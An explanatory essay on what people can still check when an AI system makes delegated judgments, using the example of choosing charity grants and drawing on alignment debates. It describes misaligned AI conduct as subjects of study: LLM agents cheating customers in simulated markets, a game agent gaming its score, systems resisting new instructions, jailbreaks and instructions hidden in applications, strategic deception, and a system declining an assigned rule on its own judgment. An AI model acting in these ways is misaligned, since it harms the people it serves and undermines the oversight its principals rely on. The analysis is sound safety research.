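# What people must still be able to check when an AI system supplies the judgment

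## Delegating a judgment and keeping the duty to check it

Delegation means giving someone else a task to carry out on one's behalf. In economics, the principal is the party that hands over the task, and the agent is the party that takes it on. A client and a lawyer have this relationship, as do a company's shareholders and its managers. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines the relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service, which includes "delegating some decision making authority to the agent". An agent in this sense therefore always decides something. An AI system can be an agent too, and its principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts and who answers for the result.

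*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) explains that principals delegate decisions because the agent is more capable, knows more or has time that costs less. The agent can use those advantages only if the principal gives it some discretion. A lawyer who had to ask before writing each sentence of a contract would save the client very little. But discretion also lets the agent do damage when its goals differ from the principal's.

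In the older economic theory, the agent is usually a human being with their own goals, such as avoiding hard work, and the principal looks for incentives that will make the agent do what the principal wants. Korinek and Balwit think AI raises a more basic problem, because people build the agent and have to give it its goals. This can fail if the principal doesn't work out what she wants, if she doesn't convey it to the system, or if the system doesn't turn what she conveyed into actions. In one of their examples, a developer named Ted wants a program for screening job applicants to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of its training data. The program still infers race from names, addresses and places of study, and its choices are biased, so Ted needs to check them even though he knows what he wants.

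Checking can also be a legal duty. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats assigning responsibility and authority as part of delegation, along with dividing up the work. An AI system cannot answer to a regulator or a court, so the responsibility has to rest with some person or body. Charity law in England and Wales is an example. *Decision-making for charity trustees* (2024), from the regulator, the Charity Commission, tells trustees, the people legally in charge of a charity, that a board remains responsible and accountable for all the decisions it delegates. The Commission's blog post *Charities and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies this to AI, stating that trustees may be failing in their duties if they make a critical decision solely on AI-generated advice, without "reasonable independent checks" of its accuracy.

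### Twenty grants from 200 applications

Suppose the director of a charitable foundation has 200 applications and money for 20 grants. She gives an AI system the applications and the foundation's statement of its purposes, and asks it to choose. It returns a list of 20 applicants with a paragraph of reasons for each, and she has to decide whether to put that list to her trustees. If it takes half an hour to read an application carefully, reading the 20 on the list would take her ten hours, while reading all 200 would take 100 hours, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

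Few foundations seem to work like this yet. *Will AI soon be reviewing your grant applications?* (Mika, 2025) reports on a survey of 529 US foundations, of which 1% used generative AI to screen applicants or help decide whom to fund. Asked about the next few years, 3% expected to use it and 19% answered "maybe". Grant decisions govern large sums in total. *Charity Commission issues new grant-making guidance* (UK Fundraising, 2026) reports that 32,661 charities in England and Wales awarded £17.84 billion in grants in 2024.

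Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial much like this example, in which AI agents analysed research proposals and then made over a thousand pairwise comparisons to produce a full ranking. The ranking and reports took two days and cost roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual first round of human review, and staff still review every proposal.

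### Execution, interpretation and evaluation

How much the director has handed over depends on what she asked for. If she wrote a rule, such as "drop every applicant that is not a registered charity, rank the rest by cost per child helped, and take the top 20", the system only has to execute it. If she asked for the 20 applications that best fit the foundation's priority of "early help for families", the system has to interpret that priority and decide, for example, whether debt advice counts as early help. The director may have a view on this that she never wrote down, and the system has to infer it. If she asked for the 20 grants that would do the most good, she has handed over evaluation. There may be no view of hers to infer, and the system has to settle, for instance, whether a small benefit to many families outweighs a large benefit to a few.

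Interpretation and evaluation are both delegated judgment because the system, not the principal, decides what she meant, what is good for someone or what is right. Real requests mix the two with execution. Even the rule about cost per child leaves open whether a child who attended once was "helped". The distinction is still useful because a more open request leaves more of the judgment to the system. Korinek and Balwit leave it to the principal to work out her own goals, but a director who asks for the most good has passed much of that work to the system as well.

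A related question is what the system's builders designed it to conform to in general, its alignment aim. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates several candidates which people often run together:

- Instructions: the system does what the principal tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: it does what the principal means by what she says.
- Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows she prefers.
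- Informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and well informed.
- Interests: it does what is objectively best for her, or good for her well-being.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that.

An AI system's aim and the request it receives can call for different amounts of judgment. A system that strictly follows instructions still has to evaluate applicants if it is told to "pick the best 20". And a system with values as its aim might decline to apply a simple ranking rule that it judged unfair to disabled applicants. Gabriel describes two possible futures. In one, a principal always supplies coherent direction and the AI remains a tool that carries it out. In the other, the principal does not supply such continuous direction, and the system needs a more robust capacity to make moral decisions of its own. What is left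 for a principal to check varies a good deal with the system's aim.

### Checking the output, the process and the outcome

The verification burden is the knowledge, effort and time a principal needs to tell a good output from a bad one. Tomašev and colleagues use a similar idea, verifiability, for how difficult and costly a result is to validate. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code are highly verifiable, while open-ended research is much less so. They treat subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference, as a separate property of a task. The distinction is useful because some matters of taste are easier to check than some matters of fact. The person whose taste counts can judge a logo at a glance, but finding out whether a parenting course reduces neglect may take years. The choice of 20 grants is awkward because it depends partly on preference and partly on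 fact.

The director can check in three places. The first is the system's output, the list of 20 grants. In ten hours of reading, she could judge whether each grant is reasonable to fund, but not whether any of the 180 applications the system passed over is better. Swapping one grant on the list for one application off it gives 3,600 alternative lists, and she hasn't read the applications she would need to compare them.

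She can also check how the system reached its choices, including which criteria it applied, what it read and how it scored the borderline cases. Process-level monitoring, as Tomašev and colleagues call it, follows the work as it happens. They consider it essential where the task is long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the answer, though it takes more resources than inspecting the result. They also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state. The paragraph of reasons beside each grant is therefore weak evidence of how the system made the choice. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities, says that when it takes up a concern it may look at the end decision but will always be interested in how the trustees made it.

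Another way to check the system is to test it on old cases. Stanford Impact Labs ran theirs on more than 200 past applications and found that it matched the human first-round reviewers at picking out the proposals the organisation had ultimately funded. This is useful evidence of agreement with past decisions but much weaker evidence of quality, since, as Stanford Impact Labs acknowledge, no objective benchmark exists for the right shortlist, and they had to use past decisions instead. The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because the funded proposals came from shortlists they drew up. If they had wrongly rejected a good proposal, the AI could get no credit for selecting it.

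Finally, the director can wait and look at the outcomes. The Charity Commission's *Making grants to charities and other organisations* asks trustees to monitor whether a recipient is keeping to the terms of its grant and whether the grant is having the intended impact, and notes that funded work is sometimes completed without having that impact. Outcomes are the closest of the three to what the foundation cares about, but they arrive after it has spent the money, and only for the 20 applicants it funded. A disappointing result may also be bad luck. The Commission holds trustees to what they could reasonably have known at the time. That seems the right standard for an AI system's choices too, but applying it means going back to check the process.

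### Errors that the principal could and could not recognise

Sometimes the director can recognize a mistake she missed once a colleague shows it to her and explains it. For example, one of the 20 "charities" may really be a company, or the system may have left a strong application off the list because it failed to read a scanned page. Ted's biased screening program seems to be a similar case, because he already held the standard that it violated.

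Sometimes a person can read the system's explanation and still be unable to tell whether its judgment is right. The system may have relied on a trial of a parenting course in large cities and misjudged whether the result would apply in a small coastal town. A director with no training in statistics hears the objection and the system's reply and cannot tell which is right. Or the system may have favoured many small benefits over a few large ones. She can see that it did so and still not know whether that was an error.

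Whether the principal could recognise an error depends as much on her as on the error. A statistician in the director's job could have judged the dispute about the trial. The two sorts of error need different remedies. More time, or someone to point to the right page, helps with mistakes the director would recognise, but for the others she has to learn more or rely on somebody who already knows. Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues reserve direct checking for principals who have the ability and tools to evaluate the result, and send everyone else to a trusted third party. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list limited attention, "expertise-limited verification", and plural and contested values as separate bottlenecks in the human supervision of AI.

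Errors that people miss even when an AI explains its judgment are a particular worry in AI safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the possibility of AI agents doing much of this research, including loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. It argues that training on human feedback is not enough for such tasks, because human approval does not indicate correctness. An overly optimistic conclusion about safety could then lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone caught the mistake.

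Economists have studied the same predicament in markets for credence goods, services such as medical, legal or financial advice where the seller knows much more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a standard model of such a market. A customer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. An expensive treatment solves both, and a cheap one solves only the small problem. A customer who gets the cheap treatment for a big problem finds out, because the problem remains. But a customer who gets the expensive treatment for a small problem can't tell from the result that the cheap one would have worked. Proof of which treatment the expert used doesn't help much, because the customer still doesn't know which one was necessary.

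Erlei and Meub had copies of the language model GPT-5.1 play both experts and customers. Without instructions to care about others, the expert agents tended to cheat, and over 16 rounds the customer agents mostly watched prices and failed to discipline the experts. These simulated markets had a built-in reward for cheating, which a system choosing grants need not have. But the gap in information does not depend on anyone's motives. If all 20 grants go reasonably well, the director has no more reason than the satisfied customer to suspect that a different choice would have been better.

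### Whether more delegation leaves less to check

Arguably, a director who delegates more of the judgment has less to worry about. If she delegates only execution, she has to write the rule herself and then check both the rule and its application. If she simply asks for good grants, she can ignore the intermediate steps and check only whether the grants are good. The UK Fundraising report quotes Mazeda Alam of the Charity Commission saying that one question must ultimately drive any funding decision: whether it will help the charity further its purpose and make a difference to the people and causes it serves. On this view, the director should answer that question herself and delegate the rest to the system.

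The rule also gave Alam a way to check the system's work, since anyone with a spreadsheet can confirm that it chose the 20 grants with the lowest cost per child. There is no comparable way to confirm that it chose the 20 that will do the most good, and that single question may be harder to answer than all the small ones it replaces. Delegating evaluation could leave the principal with fewer things to check, but make each so hard to check that she approves the list because she has no grounds to reject it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human verification as the scarce resource that limits everything else once AI can do the work itself.

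Handing over more judgment may leave a principal with less to check, or with something harder to check. Which one depends partly on whether checking is generally easier than producing, which researchers dispute. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* takes the pessimistic side, arguing that even telling an expert from a confident fool takes some expertise. If that is right, the director's ten hours of reading will help her much less when she has asked for the most good than when she has asked for the lowest cost per child.

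## What is left to check under each alignment aim

Korinek and Balwit's three steps are identifying the goal, conveying it and translating it into actions. Ted's screening program failed at the third, and they also give examples of failure at the first two. Mark identifies too narrow a goal when he builds a model to keep people engaged on a social network, and he is dismayed to find that it also polarises their politics. Tim fails to convey his goal when, getting ready for a party, he tells his phone to "call Jon" and at 11 p.m. wakes his boss instead of his brother Jonathan.

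The alignment aim determines which steps the principal does herself and which she has to check because the system has taken them over. If the system follows instructions, she identifies the goal and puts it into words, and the system only has to act on those words. If it follows intentions, it also has to work out what she left unsaid. If it acts on her preferences, her interests or moral values, it also helps identify the goal.

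To check a step, someone needs a standard to compare it with. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, call this reference information and ask whether the system's own records contain it. A made-up citation with authors, title, journal and year looks the same on the page as a real one, so a reader can't tell which it is without searching the literature. Adding a second reader doesn't help if they see only the same page. For delegated judgment, the reference could be a written rule, something the director has in mind or a moral standard that people disagree about. Who could notice an error depends largely on who has access to that reference.

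The principal also has to decide on the aim before she starts checking. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that researchers use "alignment" to mean reliable work, avoiding social harm or preventing an AI takeover, and that progress on one can set back another. The table below lists Gabriel's six aims and a seventh, the norms of a social role.

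| Alignment aim | What the system must be good at | What the principal must still know | What counts as an error | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Applying a rule exactly | Whether the rule serves her purpose | It did not apply the stated criteria | Anyone with the rule and the data |
| Expressed intentions | Understanding context and what words leave out | What she meant, before she sees the result | It acted on a reading she did not intend | The principal, or anyone with a written record of what she meant |
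| Revealed preferences | Inferring a pattern from past choices | Whether those choices deserve repeating | It departed from what her behaviour shows she prefers | The principal, or anyone who can test it on past cases |
| Informed preferences | Predicting what she would want if she knew more and reasoned well | Enough of the evidence to tell whether it would change her mind | It credited her with a choice she would not make if informed | The principal, once she has learned the evidence |
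| Interests | Knowing what makes lives go well and predicting effects | Whose interests count and what would benefit them | It chose something worse for them on the evidence available | The people affected and specialists, sometimes years later |
| Values | Moral judgment | How to recognise good moral judgment | It used the wrong criteria or weighed them badly | People with good moral judgment, who may disagree |
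| Role norms | Complying with an agreed standard | The standard, and whether it is adequate | It breached the standard | Anyone with the standard and the records |

### Instructions and intentions

Suppose the director gives the system her rule about registered charities and cost per child. A checker then has to establish whether the system applied the stated criteria, which a clerk could do. But if one charity posts leaflets to 50,000 children and another gives 40 children a year of counselling, the leaflets will cost far less per child and be put on the list. The system has made no error by the standard of its aim. Gabriel mentions an agent that developers trained to get a high score in a racing game, CoastRunners. It went in circles, scoring highly, and never finished the race. The director therefore has much more to check in her own rule than in the list. She could try the rule on a few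 applications she knows well before running it on all 200.

A system that follows her intentions should realise that leaflets aren't what she had in mind. To check this, she has to know what she did have in mind. This is often easy, but Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe an intention directly and that people easily reconstruct one afterwards. Almost any harmful result can then count as "unintended". If a grant for debt advice attracts complaints, the director may decide that she never meant to include debt advice. She may also miss a real error because the system's reasons persuade her that she meant that result all along. Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time, and concludes that alignment needs a target fixed in advance.

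### Confirming an interpretation before acting

One way to fix the target is for the system to state its interpretation and wait for approval. The AI safety researcher Seth Herd calls this "do what I mean and check". Herd is describing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and compares it to a good employee. When the boss first asks for a set of reports, the employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. Even an employee who feels certain the boss needs a holiday asks before rearranging the boss's work.

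Before it ranks anything, the system in the grant example might tell the director that it takes "early help" to mean support for a family before it reaches a crisis. It might say that this includes debt advice but not tutoring for teenagers, and that the choice affects about 30 applications. She can reply in a few minutes. Her trustees then have a written standard to compare the list with, whereas before only she could have said whether the system had understood her. The standard doesn't show that the system applied it, and it covers only the questions the system raised.

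Herd prefers this aim to value alignment, in which an AGI would act directly on human values, partly because it tolerates mistakes better. Developers wouldn't have to solve ethics first. A system that follows instructions should stop when its principal tells it to, and she can ask it what it is planning and correct it as she learns more. If a system with slightly wrong values acts on its own authority, people may never get the chance to correct it. In the comments on Herd's *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, Herd adds the condition that people catch the discrepancies before the system is a lot smarter than they are and capable of escape. The tolerance for mistakes therefore depends on checking, because people need to notice that something is wrong before they know to stop the system.

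Herd later became less confident that this would be easy. The first problem raised in Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* is that a system trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist a new one, because a change of goal would stop it from finishing. Herd suggests giving the system standing orders ranked by priority, with shutting down on request first, staying open to future instructions second and the current task last, but admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack".

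It may also be unclear who the principal is. The foundation's chair and its director could give conflicting orders, or an applicant could hide an instruction to the system in the text of an application. Herd thinks jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, could defeat the whole approach, because more emphasis on following instructions makes a model more likely to follow instructions from anyone.

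Even a perfectly obedient system is only as safe as the people who instruct it, and they may be foolish or malicious. Herd still worries about models that developers train for several things at once, including following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. If a system can remember its conclusions about how these fit together, it may change its interpretation of its goals in ways nobody predicted, so the director might confirm what "early help" means in January and have to confirm it again in June.

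Herd would probably still choose instruction-following over value alignment for a first AGI, while protesting that nobody should be building one yet. One reader argued in the comments that as requests become more varied and complex, a system can avoid harming other people only by weighing the consequences for them. This requires it to understand human values and apply them well, so the reader thought value alignment would be necessary sooner than Herd expects.

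A more basic objection is that a system can't follow intentions perfectly unless it already has the principal's values. The blog post *intent alignment seems incoherent* argues that any request in ordinary language is ambiguous, so the system must either resolve the ambiguity itself or ask. Any answer will be ambiguous too, and at some point the system has to stop asking and act. To resolve ambiguities well, and to distinguish what people want in the moment from what they would endorse on reflection, it needs a good model of their values and the motivation to act on it. Taken far enough, this becomes "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

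Herd replied that the aim covers only personal, short-term intent, which more or less means following instructions as the person intended them. Herd agreed that long-term intent alignment is "pretty much incoherent", because people have few long-term intentions. For the director, this narrower aim seems good enough in many cases. The system can ask her about debt advice without a full model of her values, since she can tell it what it doesn't know. But it has to choose which questions to ask. Two hundred applications raise hundreds of small choices, and a system that asks about page limits and not about debt advice has missed what matters to her. The objection therefore seems partly right. The system needs some knowledge of her values to check with her usefully, though less than it would need to act without checking.

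### Preferences, interests and values

A system that follows revealed preferences would learn from the foundation's past grants. Gabriel worries that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. If the foundation has mostly funded charities near its office, this could reflect a commitment to the area, or the director may simply have known the people. Both explanations fit most of the past grants, but they imply different decisions on the next strong application from far away. The director can test the system on old cases, as Stanford Impact Labs did, but she still has to know which of her old choices were good. If well-written applications have always impressed her too much, a system that copies this habit makes no error under this aim.

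Learning from the director's approval has a similar problem. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards legal answers and medical explanations that sound right to the evaluator, even if an expert would reject them on close inspection. Großmann adds that AI systems may change the preferences people later judge them by. If the director approves the system's list every year and the system learns from those approvals, after a few years it is partly learning from its own earlier lists.

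Aligning a system with a person's informed preferences is meant to correct for what she doesn't know. Suppose the system drops a mentoring scheme she has funded for years, on the grounds that she would drop it too if she had read the trials. Nobody can observe what she would have done. She could read the trials and see whether she agrees, but if she does this for every such claim, she will be doing much of the work herself. If she reads only the system's summary, her agreement may depend on what the system included. Gabriel also notes that a well-informed and logical person can still have harmful aims, so someone may also need to check whether her informed preferences are acceptable.

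If the aim is to serve people's interests, we must also ask whose. A foundation exists to help other people, so here the families' interests are mainly what matter. Li and colleagues distinguish these beneficiaries from the principal, who has the authority to set the goal. Korinek and Balwit similarly distinguish direct alignment, with the operator's goals, from social alignment, which takes account of everyone the system affects. The director may not be the best person to spot an error about the families' interests. A parent may realise within weeks that a course is useless, and a specialist in child development might have predicted it.

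Gabriel thinks that disagreement about well-being is relatively narrow, and some parts of well-being, such as health, nutrition and education, are fairly easy to measure. So a checker has more evidence for assessing a claim about well-being than a guess about what the director would want if she knew more. But measurement can't settle whether to choose many small benefits or a few large ones.

If the system's aim is to act on values, the director has to check whether it used the right criteria. It might conclude that early help is the wrong priority because teenagers leaving care need the money more, and produce a list she would never have considered. That could be a serious error or excellent advice. Gabriel points out that, in practice, a system has to follow some set of beliefs about value. The director could check whether it has described the foundation's beliefs correctly by reading the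 foundation's documents and asking the trustees. It is much harder to check whether those beliefs are right, and doing so depends on her ability to recognise good moral judgment. Li and colleagues would let the system analyse and advise on a change of goal but still leave the decision to the principal.

### Whether good values leave less to check

A system with good values would have warned the director that her rule favoured leaflets over counselling. She wouldn't have needed to anticipate every loophole in her instructions, because the system wouldn't have exploited them. It could also have acted sensibly when something unexpected came up and nobody was available to ask.

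People already rely on others whose priorities differ somewhat from their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of financial advisers, who charge fees that clients would rather not pay, and doctors, who spend less time thinking about each case than patients would like. Delegating to them still makes sense because their competence outweighs the misalignment. In the paper's model, the choice to delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its "reach", meaning the decisions and options available to it.

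In the model, Alice can do better or worse by delegating to Bob than by deciding herself. In one example, a box contains a payoff of −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. Alice would open it, since the average is 2. Bob can rule out one of the two payoffs that aren't in the box before deciding, but he values every payoff either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. If he decides for her, she gets about 1.92 on average, slightly less than if she decides herself. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can open two good boxes that she can't, and she should delegate to him even if he charges a small fee. The director's position may be closer to the second example, because a system that considers all 200 applications could find better grants than she can in ten hours, even if its priorities differ slightly from hers.

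These examples involve particular kinds of decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal needs far stronger conditions to be willing to delegate every possible decision. Even if the agent shares her values, she must trust it totally, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect that too. If their values might differ, she also needs near-perfect alignment.

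The principal still needs some evidence about the agent's values and competence. If the director can judge the system by telling its good choices from its bad ones, she is already doing the check that its good values were supposed to spare her. Testing it on cases where people agree about the answer would help, but Großmann cites a theoretical result that a finite number of observations can't generally certify how a system will behave across an unlimited range of situations. That result doesn't rule out good evidence about a narrow task. Großmann also cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that good test results may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

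Patients don't usually investigate their doctors' values either, because they can rely on medical schools, licensing bodies, other doctors and the courts to do some of the checking. The example of doctors therefore shows that an individual can get by with very little checking, but it doesn't show that little checking is needed overall. If trustworthy examiners did the same for AI systems, thousands of users could share one thorough investigation, which would spare the director substantial work.

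Better behaviour can also remove some warning signs that are easy to spot. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that better-aligned models avoid obvious errors, follow formatting conventions and cite sources more reliably, which makes their output harder to distinguish from careful human work by surface checks alone. According to the paper, people who check records of how the work was done shouldn't have the same problem. So good values would probably reduce the number of errors but could make the remaining ones harder to find. Since the director is delegating only one kind of decision, evidence about how the system chooses grants would be more useful to her than a general assurance that its values are good.

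### Norms for the system's role

Another possibility is to give the system a standard that other people can check. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and that stakeholders should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. They think much of today's training already works this way. Developers who ask people to compare a model's answers usually ask which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, so the raters' choices are judgments about those standards more than reports of what they personally want.

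For a grant assessor, the norms might be to read every application in full, use only the published criteria, apply them the same way to everyone and record a reason for each rejection. A trustee could find a breach of these norms in the records, and a rejected applicant might find one in the reason they received. Tan and colleagues say that norms also make the system's task easier, because it has to comply with a limited set of constraints instead of inferring many preferences. This should make the system easier to check too.

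Li and colleagues describe a case where the standard was clear. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after their trip, which the airline did not allow. Nobody had to know the chatbot's values to see that the answer was wrong. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Some norms could make the principal's own judgment easier. Tan and colleagues' ideal assistant is aware of its uncertainty about what someone wants and, when two options are hard to compare, helps them make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. The director might then get 15 clear recommendations, plus ten candidates for the last five places and an explanation of how those ten differ.

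Helping people to check could also be a norm. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) scores benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, on whether they measure this. A benchmark scores 0 if it measures only answer quality, and 1 if it includes explanations or evidence but doesn't test whether they help. To score 2, it must measure whether the system helps a user verify, criticise or understand the output. A test that only checked whether each grant came with a paragraph of reasons would score 1.

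A system could follow every norm for grant assessors and still choose a mediocre list, because many lists would comply. The norms may also be bad, or the people who negotiated them may have left out those with the most to lose. Großmann raises a related problem with the proposal that AI should follow principles from a fair process, since people then have to define a fair process instead of finding the right values. A process still seems easier to check, because anyone can read a published one and object to it, while the director may have no way to inspect a system's values.

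## Whether checking is easier than producing

Once the director knows what she still has to check, she needs to find out how much work the checking will take. If it takes as much work as choosing the grants herself, she gains little by delegating. Researchers call the difference in difficulty between producing and checking an answer the generation-verification gap, and many of them think checking is usually easier.

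Jan Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation. He notes that football fans who could never play professionally can see which side is winning, shoppers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build either, and employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

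That level of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they share a bias. Leike claims only that reviewers can tell which papers belong in the conference, not that those papers advance human knowledge.

Leike also gives exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to find out whether a pill contains what the label promises, and poor products often flood the market. It is also easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a signature is genuine. The director therefore needs to know whether her list of grants is easier to check than to produce.

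### Answers that come with a witness

Computer scientists have a precise version of Leike's idea. Suppose six applicants ask for £13,000, £19,000, £27,000, £34,000, £41,000 and £58,000, and the director wants to know whether any combination would use up exactly £100,000. Six requests allow 64 combinations, and 40 requests would allow over a trillion, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. But if someone suggests £13,000, £19,000, £27,000 and £41,000, she can check the answer by adding four numbers.

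The suggested combination is a witness, which is extra information that makes a claim easy to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without a witness. Computer scientists widely believe that P and NP are different, which would make some answers harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it. The gap may be smaller than they thought. OpenAI has refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve one standard NP problem grows exponentially with its size, and IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* mentions new attacks on encryption that build on the refutation.

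When the answer is "no", there is no witness to check. No combination of the six requests comes to exactly £101,000, but the director can't confirm this by looking at any single combination. She would have to go through all 64 or find an argument that rules them out together. Similarly, a colleague could show that the system passed over a better application by producing that application, but nobody could show that it didn't by producing one.

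### Halting programs and piles of sand

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people read too much into NP. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ amounts to believing that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample, which lies outside NP, is writing a computer program that halts. This is trivial, since the program can print one word and stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

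Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most people get the intuition that checking is easier than producing from everyday life, not from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it. Investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it.

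Christiano thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases can be hard to check. If you ask someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, they can easily make one of 12 inches. If they bring you a pile of 6.0000001 inches, checking it will take very precise instruments and perhaps a better definition of "tall", but you can just ask them to make it taller. Similarly, you might ask for a program that halts and get one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, which will halt only if there is one. You don't have to work out whether there is, because you can send the program back and ask for a simpler one.

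Another reader offered a cleaner example than the halting program. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is much harder for someone who sees only the result to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. Whoever did the multiplication can supply the primes, however. Few people would recognise 221 as the product of two primes, but anyone can check that it is 13 times 17. This supports Christiano's reply, because it suggests that a principal can often demand the witness (here, the two primes) along with the work.

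Wentworth answered that checking gets hard when someone may be trying to fool the checker. The checker has to be ready for anything that person might submit, and sending back unclear work doesn't help, because the person will look for work that seems clear but is wrong. He also thought Christiano's everyday examples came from a biased sample, since people mostly outsource tasks they can check. Reviewing a paper is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, Wentworth thought, almost nobody would feel competent to review. It is also easier to write secure software than to verify that a piece of software is secure.

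Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, but pointed out that if an error meant death, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought a principal needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not near certainty, in order to delegate. He agreed that an attacker has the advantage, because the attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But once somebody has found the flaw, it is usually easy to confirm. Christiano expected AI critics to do much of this searching by pointing out flaws in other systems' work. He challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that people would struggle to recognise even after hearing it explained.

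Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such vulnerabilities if they existed, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare. He pointed to juries, which are notoriously unreliable, as a sign that ordinary people can miss a flaw in one lawyer's argument even after another lawyer exposes it. Another reader objected that juries may be unreliable for other reasons.

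Christiano thought the question was easier to test than Wentworth suggested. Researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or 100 hours to recognise, and can ask people to construct such flaws. In software, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can also settle any dispute about it by attacking the system. Christiano had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

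### Which claims survive

The halting program shows that checking isn't always easier than producing, but it is less relevant to delegation, because someone who delegates work can usually decide what form of work to accept. The director could refuse any application whose figures she can't reconstruct. But if she rejects everything that is hard to assess, she may end up funding leaflets rather than counselling, because the cost per child of leaflets is easy to calculate.

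A reviewer must also notice that something is unclear before sending work back. One reader of Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* distinguished outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from outputs that a reviewer confidently approves after overlooking something. This reader thought a good reviewer would rarely be confident and wrong, though bugs still slip through. That seems plausible for honest work by a colleague, but it is less reassuring if the system has learned from people's approval, because it may have learned to sound clear to them. Wentworth's point about adversaries therefore applies to some systems that do not aim to deceive anyone.

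Christiano's claim about confirming flaws is well supported in software, where people can run the code. The director could confirm just as easily that the system failed to read a scanned page. But she has no test that would settle the dispute about whether a trial in large cities applies to her town. Wentworth's worry about flaws that nobody notices is also strongest where no experiment can settle the matter, and the software contest provides little evidence about those cases.

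Another reader also pointed out to Christiano that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none remain. How much this matters depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. A foundation that makes one poor grant in 20 can still do a lot of good. Wentworth is mainly worried about AI systems powerful enough to kill everyone. In the comments on his later post, he argues that a single property could block delegation if it is both necessary for survival and hard to verify. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether it will build another AI. A critic replied that deception takes many forms, and that developers can detect some of them and use what they learn to adjust the system's training. That could reduce the risk considerably, but it wouldn't show that no deception remained.

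### The refrigerator

In the same post, Wentworth says that if he picked a random thing in his house and researched it thoroughly, he thinks he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He sometimes gets a sore neck at his desk, for example, and only later works out that his screen is at an awkward angle. Manufacturers have little reason to fix problems that don't affect what people buy.

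A reader who shares Christiano's view replied that Wentworth's refrigerator example shows only that checking isn't easy, while the claim was that checking is easier than producing. The refrigerator may have hidden faults, but Wentworth would find it much harder to build a better one from scratch. The reply is fair, but it also shows why a principal needs more than this comparison. Checking 20 grants could take a tenth of the work of choosing them and still be more than the director can manage, or miss the errors that matter most.

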